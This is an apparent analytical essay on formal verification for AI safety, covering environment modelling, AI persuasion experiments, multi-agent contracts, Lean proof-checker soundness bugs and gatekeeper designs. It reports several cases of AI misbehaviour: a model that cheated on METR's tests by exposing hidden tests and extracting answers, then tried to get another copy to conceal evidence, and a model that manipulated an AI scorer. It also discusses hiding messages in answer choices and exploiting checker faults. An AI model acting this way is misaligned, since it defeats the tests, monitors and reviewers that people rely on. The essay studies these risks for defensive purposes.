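Developers of ordinary software restrict the environment too. A kernel must withstand any program, but most proofs about other software cover only callers that use it properly. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Pre-QED* how to specify such callers for libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs use. They start from OSS-Verify, a project in which the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem had AI agents write machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. To save developers from writing specifications, OSS-Verify proves that each library's existing fuzzing programs never crash. But a fuzzing program typically makes one fixed series of calls, so the proof covers only that way of using the library.

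Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The fuzzing program reads once and provably never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the library reads 16 bytes past the end, because it compares each request with the stream's total length instead of the length that remains.

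Lim and colleagues replace the fuzzing program with one that can make any legal series of calls. AI agents extract the rules for legal calls from the library's code and documentation, and people review the result. One such rule is that a program may read from a stream only after opening it and before closing it. A proof about the new program would cover every caller that follows the rules. The team built these programs for 29 libraries. On average, the programs use 89 percent of a library's functions, compared with 22 percent for the fuzzing programs. The proofs are harder because the library's state now carries over from one call to the next, and the team has left them for others to attempt. It also left out two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could have properly reviewed such large specifications.

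For these libraries, E is the set of callers that follow the rules, and a crash caused by breaking them is the caller's fault. This is reasonable because programmers can find the rules in the code and documentation and follow them. But no documentation lists the permitted ways to react to an email. The customer who paid without telephoning broke no rule, and leaving him out of E would not protect him.

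Developers can also begin with few assumptions and add more later. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), a checker looks for inputs that make a function fail, and an AI agent judges whether each one could occur in practice. If an input could not occur, the tool adjusts the specification and tries again. Developers can often confirm this judgement for code by looking at every place that calls the function. The equivalent judgement about people is that nobody would fall for a particular message, and victims of fraud show how often such judgements are wrong.

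### Models that may be vague but must omit nothing

Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model of people does not have to predict what each person will do. She wants sound overapproximations, like the model she suggested for DNA. The model M must include everything that could happen, but it may also include much that never does. The post gives the views of its own authors, not of everyone behind the 2024 proposal.

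In Ammann's example, a model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If a component is safe up to 60 degrees, an engineer can prove it safe without knowing whether the temperature will be 20 or 49. She would combine such ranges with probabilities, so that a model could give the odds for one quantity and only a limit for another.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As she acknowledges, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from the rubber. The robot therefore shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that such a model can be proven sound.

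A sound model is useless if it allows so many behaviors that the property fails in at least one of them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative enough to avoid vacuous guarantees. Ammann had written that the approach is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to, partly because they might model and exploit human psychology. Another commenter on Ammann's post, who had studied program synthesis, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and how they would specify that an AI system won't exploit it.

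In the mail agent example, some customers pay without checking, so a sound model has to include such a customer, and the property then fails. If the engineers leave that customer out, the property may hold, but the model is no longer sound. Better psychology would help only if it could establish that no customer ever reacts to a given message in a given way. Psychologists mostly find tendencies and averages, which do not rule out exceptions.

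Ammann, who recommends the method for systems such as electrical grids, considers it less suitable where the result depends on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers evens those actions out. Suppose 10,000 households each have a two-kilowatt heater that is on a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Total demand averages 2,000 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 60, so a model that predicts demand of at most 2,400 kilowatts will almost never be wrong, although it predicts nothing about any one household. This averaging depends on the households deciding independently. If an AI system tells them all that electricity will be cheap for the next hour, they may all switch their heaters on at once and draw 20,000 kilowatts.

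For the most dangerous systems, Ammann proposes restricting what they can communicate. The system would have to supply an answer to a stated problem, with proofs that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits, enough to start hiding a message. Ammann would accept a limit of a few bits if uniqueness were too hard to prove.

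Restricting an AI to tasks with provably unique solutions is a constraint on its interface and requires no model of the reader's mind, although even a correct answer can affect people once they act on it. The system could not write an explanation, negotiate or compose a letter of condolence, because none of these has a single correct wording. A commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would remain under this restriction. An estimate would also indicate how narrow the guarantee is.

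Another supporter of guaranteed safety suggested a looser rule, under which a system may influence people's minds only by achieving goals they agreed on beforehand. A critic replied that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly. Applying the rule also requires a way to tell which changes in someone's mind came from achieving the agreed goal, which again requires a model of the person.

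### How much a conversation can change people

People are hard to model separately from a system that can change their beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how large such changes can be in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, and rated the position again. The team randomly assigned them to an AI system or a human persuader and did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

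| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6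 raised it by 21.3 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. This is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but a fraud can succeed even if the persuasion is short-lived.

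Suppose a proof relies on a human reviewer to reject harmful plans, and tests show that she rejects 99 percent of them when she reads neutral summaries. That figure may no longer apply if the AI system writes its own case for each plan. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems could persuade the people who audit them, though they didn't test it. Their participants were volunteers with little at stake, talking to systems instructed to persuade, so the study gives no failure rate for reviewers. It is still a good reason not to treat a reviewer's judgement as independent of what she reads.

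We also can't safely assume that readers notice falsehoods. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Persuasion depended more on how many checkable claims a conversation contained than on how many were accurate.

The experiments suggest that limits on message length and pace would be a useful property to verify at the interface. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Engineers could prove that a system never exceeds such limits, whoever is reading. They would still need experiments to show that the limits reduce persuasion, and even the limited AI was as persuasive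 as some of the best debaters in the world.

### Habits that change after deployment

People can also change their behaviour without anyone trying to persuade them. Suppose the company with the mail agent used to change its bank details once in ten years, and every customer telephoned to check. A model based on records from that time would contain only customers who check. The agent then starts sending account notices every week, and customers get used to them and stop calling, which makes the model inaccurate.

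In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, draws a related distinction between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. A model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how a car's safety changes as its own sensors degrade. Deploying an AI system is such a change, so records from before deployment may be a poor guide to what happens afterward, even if the model fits them perfectly. According to Zou, today's learned world models usually leave out the causal relationships and operating assumptions that a safety argument needs.

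The change could also make people safer. Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether people will learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from AI, but call the evidence for this weak, because studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A modeller who can't tell which way habits will change has to allow for both directions, which makes M larger and the property harder to prove.

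Engineers have misjudged a change of environment before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. The tanker's record may have been accurate, but it was evidence about a different environment with different pilots.

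Ammann recommends watching for such changes with a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and switches to a more cautious mode if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one gives no protection once its assumptions fail, so it makes sense to check them. It is difficult to find something to measure that reveals the change early enough. The company can't see whether a customer is about to pay a criminal, but it can count telephone calls. If each notice used to bring 40 calls and now brings 10, the model is out of date, though the company may learn this only after the first fraud.

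### Harmless answers that combine into harm

Several outputs can also cause harm together even if each one meets its specification. Suppose one AI agent tells an employee that the ten people in a department earn £52,000 on average, and another tells her that the average is £50,000 without the director. Neither answer reveals anyone's salary, but together they show that the director earns 10 × 52,000 − 9 × 50,000 = £70,000. If the specification requires only that no single answer reveal a salary, both agents satisfy it.

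Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that models that each pass a safety evaluation can still cause harm together, either because someone combines them for that purpose or by accident. They note that current evaluations examine systems one at a time, and that small errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound when many interact.

The salary example can be fixed by stating the property over everything the employee has been told. If a single agent gives both answers, it can keep a record and refuse the second question. If two companies run the agents, neither has the full record. Each could protect itself by assuming that the employee may already know anything, but then even the average of ten salaries is unsafe, because she may know the other nine. Making the model of what readers know sound therefore quickly leaves the agent unable to answer.

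### Promises between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard way to prove properties of systems with many parts. Engineers prove how each part behaves under assumptions about the others, then check that the others meet those assumptions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, which means that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. Proving each part separately avoids examining every combination of states. Ten agents with 100 states each have 10²⁰ combinations, but each of the ten separate proofs may need to consider only 100 states, plus whatever the assumptions allow.

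Suppose a shop's agent sends orders to a warehouse's agent. The warehouse's agent answers every order within a minute, provided it receives no more than ten a minute. The shop's agent sends no more than ten a minute, provided it received answers to all the orders from the previous minute, since it resends unanswered orders. Each guarantee relies on the other, but both can be proved one minute at a time. In the first minute there are no old orders to resend, so the shop's agent stays within its limit and the warehouse's agent answers everything. The same is then true of the second minute and every later minute.

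The method also shows who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose contract lets it issue refunds only up to an authorised limit and assumes that a separate service supplies valid authorisations. If the service mistakenly authorises £5,000 instead of £50, the agent can pay out £5,000 without breaking its contract. The company still loses the money, but it knows that the authorisation service needs repair.

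Kroll and colleagues object to judging safety by components, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Assume-guarantee reasoning answers part of this objection. If engineers derive a property of the whole system from the guarantees of its parts, no accident can violate that property while those guarantees hold. Checking each part separately shows nothing about the whole. Engineers still have to identify the right property and make realistic assumptions. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof, for demonstration only, that a component stays consistent if no component of its kind ever aborts. The proof is valid, but it would be useless for a system where components do abort.

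With learned agents, the hard part is proving that each one keeps its promise. No verifier can analyse a large language model, and its owner may retrain it next month without telling the other companies that rely on it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* avoids the need to analyse the model by giving each agent a "shield" that limits the actions it can choose, so that keeping the promise doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. A shield could enforce a limit of ten orders a minute, but not a promise to negotiate honestly, because nobody can state that promise exactly in terms of permitted actions.

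*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general framework for verifying systems of several agents from their parts, and calls adapting these contracts to language-model agents an open challenge. Verification researchers do have a logic for more traditional agents, which they can use to reason about what a group of agents could bring about whatever the others did. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a lighter alternative for language models that negotiate with each other. A program checks each message against fixed rules as it arrives, which is practical in a running system but proves nothing about the negotiation as a whole.

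Hammond and colleagues note that an agent that performs well when trained alone may face different conditions once other learning agents are present, and that agents trained in the same way may collude or fail together. This matters particularly when one model is supposed to check another. They trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how inserted instructions can manipulate such models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases and obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10, but it never tried when told that the scorers would be people.

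The 4 percent figure is weak evidence about current systems because the model is old and the documents had supplied the idea. But the experiment shows how an assumption about one agent can depend on what another agent writes. A simple program could reject every score above ten, and engineers could prove that it does so for any review. That proof would not rule out the scorer being persuaded to give a bad review ten out of ten.

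## Assumptions that fail by chance and assumptions that are searched for

An AI system that persuades its reviewer to approve a bad plan has made one of its own guarantee's assumptions false. Cosmic rays can do the same to a kernel, but only at random. A capable AI system might look for the assumption that is easiest to break, or for a harm that the specification doesn't mention. This possibility gives the best argument that guarantees for AI are more brittle than a kernel's:

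1. Every guarantee about a real system has gaps, where an assumption can be false or the specification is silent.
2. Search finds gaps that chance would almost never hit.
3. A capable AI system is able to search for the gaps in its own guarantee.
4. Some systems will do so, because a gap helps them score well or reach a goal.
5. So a guarantee about such a system will fail sooner than a kernel's, even if its assumptions are just as good.

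The record of verified software supports the first premise, but a guarantee is brittle only if it relies on a false assumption. A gap in the specification makes the guarantee narrower, not brittle.

### From one in a billion to almost certain

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of hitting a gap, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts hits it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

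Suppose each attempt has a probability p of one in 10⁹ of finding the gap. A tester who makes a million attempts then has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. The chance is about 9.5 percent for 10⁸ attempts and 99.995 percent for 10¹⁰. A service that answers a billion requests a day would reach 10¹⁰ attempts in ten days, even if no one were looking for the gap.

Directed search does much better than random guessing because each attempt can use what earlier ones revealed. Suppose the gap opens only for one nine-digit number. Each random guess has a one in 10⁹ chance of being right. If an error message reveals how many digits are right, an attacker can find each digit in at most ten tries, so 90 tries are enough. An attacker who can read the number in the source code needs only one try.

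By chance, 10¹⁰ requests would hit the gap about ten times. Once a searcher knows the number, she and anyone she tells can hit the gap with every later request.

Search also weakens the protection of having two checkers. If each misses one bad input in 10⁹, and their faults are unrelated, a random bad input gets past both with probability 10⁻¹⁸. But a searcher who can try each checker separately needs only about 10⁹ attempts per checker to find an input it misses. If she can then combine the two faults in one input, she gets past both after about 2 × 10⁹ attempts instead of 10¹⁸.

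Some assumptions can't be made to fail by searching for a weakness. For example, no program can cause a cosmic ray to flip a bit in memory. But programs can flip bits in other ways. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post in which two practitioners of formal methods make a bet, mentions an attack called Rowhammer, which exploits the physics of memory chips. By accessing some memory cells over and over, a program can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. An engineer who estimated the rate of flipped bits from the rate of cosmic rays would badly underestimate the risk from such a program.

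Flaws in unverified software can go undiscovered for decades if they are left to surface by chance. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that survived more than two decades of use and review. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found it with an AI agent. LWN reports that a short script repeatedly asked the agent to find a vulnerability and pointed it to a file.

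### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, a search found a way to defeat a proof checker. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, a verification researcher, published an apparent disproof written in the proof language Lean.

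Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every Lean proof, accepted the proof and reported that it relied on no added axioms. A second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language, also accepted it.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a fault in the kernel, reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour later. Brossard's security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), describes a demonstration that used the same fault to prove that 0 = 1. The advisory, dated 2 August, says that no stable release contained the repair yet, but the project's own account, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), dates a corrected release to 28 July.

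The fault was a missing check in Lean's kernel, which has to make sure that each new type of mathematical object a user defines makes sense. In one complicated kind of definition, the kernel did not check an ingredient that the finished definition did not use, so that ingredient could contain a meaningless expression. Lean's developers call this a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic, according to extracts from their analysis that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

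nanoda did examine that ingredient, but it had an unrelated fault: it failed to check a name in another kind of expression. Bailey's checker had received a repair for this a week before the Lean report, but the disproof passed a version from before the repair. Kumar's proof hid, in the place that Lean's kernel never examined, an expression that the old nanoda accepted.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for several checkers, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That was true of Lean's kernel and nanoda, but it didn't help, because a proof can exploit a different bug in each. Brossard concludes that independent rechecking was not enough. Lean's developers conclude that rechecking still works, since the false proof needed two faults and the current nanoda would have rejected it. Both are right, but only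 users who had updated nanoda were protected. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

An honest mathematician would almost certainly never have triggered this fault, because Lean's front end, which translates what people write into a form the kernel can check, rejects such definitions. To trigger it, someone had to write a program that bypassed the front end and sent the definition straight to the kernel. The fault therefore hardly mattered to people who wanted a correct proof, but it meant that anyone who had to accept proofs from someone they didn't trust couldn't rely on the kernel's check.

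The same distinction applies to seL4. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, points out that researchers have also found such faults in Isabelle, the program that checked seL4's proofs. But the seL4 team was not trying to deceive Isabelle, so a fault there would matter only if one of the team's own mistakes happened to coincide with it. An untrusted AI system writing a proof about its own conduct could search for a fault in the same version of Isabelle and exploit it. This is the clearest way an AI guarantee could be more brittle than a kernel's when both rest on the same assumptions.

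### What part AI played

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expected more cases like this one. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he wrote in a comment that Brossard quotes. (A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a false proof.)

The Collatz case is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Lean's release notes name Kumar as the discoverer, and the developers' analysis adds only that he produced the disproof "with AI assistance". Kumar believes that the timing of the two faults was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. According to the post about the bet, he used the fault in launching his company, which relies on a verified proof checker that he helped to write. So a person chose the target and had a reason to publicise the result, and these accounts don't establish how much of the work AI did.

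Other faults give better evidence that AI can find such gaps. The notes to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released three days before Kumar's disproof, credit Patrick Hulin with finding a different kernel fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in how Lean splits up text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that this fault, though outside the kernel, led Lean to accept a nonsensical proof.

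OpenAI's internal models then found three more faults that let Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Daniel Selsam reported them, and Lean's developers fixed them in September. According to the notes to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the faults. An OpenAI agent used another fault to build two exploits, and nanoda rejected both. All three faults required deliberately constructed input, so they endanger only people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

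These cases support the third premise, that AI systems can search for gaps, but people started most of these searches. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the Collatz repair, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without someone explicitly asking it to. He has seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

### Systems that exploit how they are scored

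The fourth premise, that some systems will search without anyone asking them to, has better support outside theorem proving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

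METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

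| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, but the gap between the first and the last is still informative. Someone who looked only at which solutions passed would have credited the model with completing tasks over 20 times as long. The tests were a proxy for solving the task, and the model often passed them without solving it.

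OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but the finding is unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little reason to suspect that the review biased it in the company's favor. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed trait of the model. No one claimed to have proved these tests secure. The result shows that a trained system may look for gaps without being asked, but not that it would find one in a well-made proof. In 2026, AI agents under test also reached outside systems from environments that people had presumed isolated.

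A system can learn to exploit gaps without any wish to deceive, because training is itself a search. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose the score is whether a proof checker accepts the answer, and one attempt in a million happens to exploit a fault in the checker. If each round of training doubles the share of such attempts, nearly every attempt will exploit the fault after about 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

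This worries Max, one of the two people who made the bet. AI companies want to train models on Lean proofs because a machine can score them. He also suspects that OpenAI's models may have discovered some of the Lean faults while cheating in training, not in deliberate tests. He offers no evidence for this, and Lean's notes on the September faults attribute them to adversarial testing.

### What defenders can do

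The argument's conclusion compares AI guarantees with a kernel's, but kernels have always faced deliberate attackers. seL4's integrity theorem covers every such attacker, so within the model an attempt to overwrite protected data has zero probability of success. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is therefore also zero. Search can succeed only where the model is wrong or the theorem does not apply. Testing gives no such protection, which is a good reason to want proofs against a system that searches.

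Kernels will also face the same attackers, searching for assumptions they can break. LWN reports that Carlini expected freely downloadable models to match his method within about six months, which would put it within reach of anyone with a computer. An AI system running as a user program on seL4 could look for timing channels or try Rowhammer. A fair comparison therefore assumes equally capable attacks on the AI guarantee and the kernel guarantee, and much of the difference between them then disappears. The remaining differences are that a kernel never searches for gaps in its own guarantee and that the seL4 team did not have to accept its proofs from the party those proofs were meant to restrain.

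Defenders can use a published list of assumptions to decide where to look, but attackers can read it too. Kumar's model may have used the report about nanoda to locate a fault in older versions. Defenders still have some advantages. Thomas, who took the other side of the bet and writes Lean tools for a living, expects AI systems to cheat and more faults to appear, but he is betting that people will notice. A false proof has to look normal however people inspect it. The one about Collatz did not, because writing its malformed definition as ordinary source code would produce an error at once.

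The two have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will get past the recommended checking tool and then mislead experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. The Collatz disproof doesn't count, because both human reviewers and Claude could find the trick. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof that nobody could read in full.

AI also makes proofs and repairs easier to produce. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers searched the kernel for related weaknesses, and the notes to *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list twelve changes. At least five fixed soundness bugs, two of which affected the recommended checking tool when people used it without an outside checker. Breitner wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

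On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude's help, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct a day later, after several checkers had accepted it. Their statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), says there are formal proofs, relative to set theory, that con-leche and one other checker cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also read an inert copy of the source, so no program hidden in it could interfere with them.

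A verified checker replaces the assumption that the checker has no exploitable fault with narrower assumptions, such as that set theory is consistent and that the machine runs the checker correctly. A searcher can still attack the machine, but no longer the checker's reasoning. This reduces brittleness, and it came within four months of the Collatz case.

Keeping up with repairs is harder when faults arrive in large numbers. Carlini had several hundred possible Linux bugs that he could not report because nobody had yet confirmed them by hand. A commentator quoted by LWN doubts that volunteer projects could keep up even if every report were valid. People can also repair only the faults they know about. OpenAI reported the Lean faults its models found, but a system that benefits from a fault would have a reason to hide it. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct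 another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

This pressure exists only if the system seeks gaps. A small network that advises aircraft can't search for anything while it runs, so its assumptions fail by chance, as a kernel's usually do. This point is less useful for a capable agent, since people want the guarantee partly because they can't tell what the agent is trying to do. If the guarantee holds only for agents that don't look for gaps, someone must first show that the agent doesn't look for them, and a proof about its outputs doesn't show this. An agent that does look can find gaps outside what the proofs cover, which is where both faults in lean-zip were.

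### When a narrow guarantee does harm

A narrow guarantee may prevent far less harm than people expect if the system searches for what the specification leaves out. Suppose there are 100 equally easy ways to misuse a system, a proof rules out 99 of them, and a human reviewer catches half of the remaining attempts. If 1,000 attempts each use a way chosen at random, about ten get past the proof and five past the reviewer. If the attempts come from a system that searches until it finds the one way the proof doesn't rule out, all 1,000 get past the proof and 500 past the reviewer, as many as would have succeeded with the reviewer alone.

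Now suppose the owner trusts the proof and dismisses the reviewer. This does little harm if attempts are random, because ten succeed instead of five. But against a system that searches, 1,000 succeed instead of 500, so the owner would have been better off without the proof. A narrow guarantee becomes harmful like this when the system can find and gain from something the specification omits, and people have given up other protections because of the proof. The same can happen with a proxy property such as a list of forbidden DNA sequences, if an AI system designs sequences to get past the list and the laboratory has stopped reviewing orders.

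Training against the check can create this situation even if the system initially tries all 100 ways equally often. Attempts that use the 99 blocked ways earn nothing, so training gradually concentrates the remaining attempts on the one way the check misses. METR has a similar worry about monitoring. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, since penalising suspicious thoughts could teach a model to hide them. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour, and said it might worry more about a later model that appeared to cheat much less.

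## Proving the checks around a model instead of the model

If proving things about an AI model is this hard, an engineer can instead put a small, human-written program between the model and the world, and prove that program correct. Researchers call this program a gatekeeper because it lets an output take effect only if the output meets a specification. The program that compares the mail agent's recipients with a list is a simple gatekeeper.

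Proving the gatekeeper instead of the model brings back much of what made seL4 provable. People design the gatekeeper, so they can give it a structure that suits a proof and choose an exact property for it to enforce. The proof can also allow the model to produce any output, just as seL4's integrity theorem allows a user program to do anything. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably meet requirements set by people is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Omohundro has since agreed with critics that verifying large networks directly is unlikely to be practical, and says this is why he relies on gatekeepers.

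### Checking the answer

In Omohundro's design, people give the model a problem and an exact specification S. The model returns an answer y and a proof that y meets S. A proof checker verifies each step of the proof, and the gatekeeper releases y only if every step is valid. If y will control a physical system, S must also include safety conditions.

The design works because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding 83 and 97 takes a search, but checking them takes one multiplication. Similarly, a proof about a plan for an electrical grid might have millions of steps, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark (2025) says the program needed for verification is just 300 lines of Python. Even a short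 checker can have faults, as Lean's did in the Collatz case, so the gatekeeper needs a checker that has itself been verified.

Ammann also requires a proof that no other answer is correct, which stops the model from hiding a message in its choice of answer. For 12, the model could choose between 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, since both meet the specification above. It has no such choice for 8,051, and it can prove this by showing that 83 and 97 are prime. The gatekeeper must also withhold the proofs, because most theorems have many proofs and the model could hide a message in its choice of proof.

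The model can still convey one bit per question by answering or declining. Over a thousand questions, it could convey up to a thousand bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, so the total also depends on the number of questions.

Engineers can often make an answer unique by tightening the specification S. Many delivery schedules may get every parcel to its destination on time, but if S requires the cheapest one, and the first in alphabetical order if several tie, only one schedule meets it. This makes the proof much harder. The model can show that a schedule works by checking each delivery, but it has to rule out every alternative to show that the schedule is the cheapest.

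### A backup that takes over in time

A robot or a power station needs a new decision every second, and the model may be unable to supply a proof with each one. Ammann suggests a design for such cases called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a more conservative backup. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A gatekeeper lets the advanced controller act only as long as the system will stay in recoverable states.

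Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall. Each second, a controller can raise the speed by one metre per second, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and the robot then travels at the new speed for that second. The backup controller always brakes. Under the backup, a robot at speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stops, so a state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. The robot is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, and the advanced controller's next two commands would each raise the speed by one.

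| State | Speed (m/s) | Distance to the wall (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| After speeding up once | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| After speeding up twice | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The gatekeeper allows the first increase in speed but not the second. After the second, the robot would still be three metres from the wall, but no controller could stop it in time. The backup instead brakes from speed 4, and the robot stops two metres from the wall. Nobody had to know why the advanced controller commanded a higher speed. The gatekeeper also had to check at most two steps ahead, which is why Ammann thinks guarantees over short periods can be useful.

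The proof assumes that the brakes work as modelled. If the floor is wet and the robot takes two seconds to lose each metre per second of speed, it needs v² metres to stop. From speed 4 that is 16 metres, so the robot hits the wall. The engineers could allow for wet floors by using v² as the stopping distance in the gatekeeper. The robot could then keep its speed of 3 for one more second, which would leave it 9 metres from the wall and needing 9 to stop, but it could not speed up. The guarantee would depend less on the floor, but the robot would be slower even when the floor is dry.

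The engineers could instead keep the faster rule and add a runtime monitor of the kind Ammann recommends, but the monitor has to detect a wet floor early. If it detects the water only when the backup starts braking at speed 4, the robot is already too close to the wall. Testing the brakes briefly at the start of each shift would give the monitor time to impose a lower speed limit.

Anyone who plans for a monitor concedes part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection by accepting that the guarantee is only conditional. One supporter of guaranteed safe AI admits that the name is a misnomer if the method supplies only some of several imperfect layers of protection. He argues that the proofs are still valuable because errors can then come only from the gap between the model and the world or the gap between the specification and what people want. The robot's engineers, for example, don't need to test the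 advanced controller for collisions and can spend that time on the floor and the brakes.

Black-box simplex is useful only if there is a safe state to return to and time to reach it. A warehouse robot can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft's backup would have to be able to land it. A chatbot that has just told someone a convincing lie may have no backup, because no later message is sure to undo the effect.

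### A verified layer around an agent

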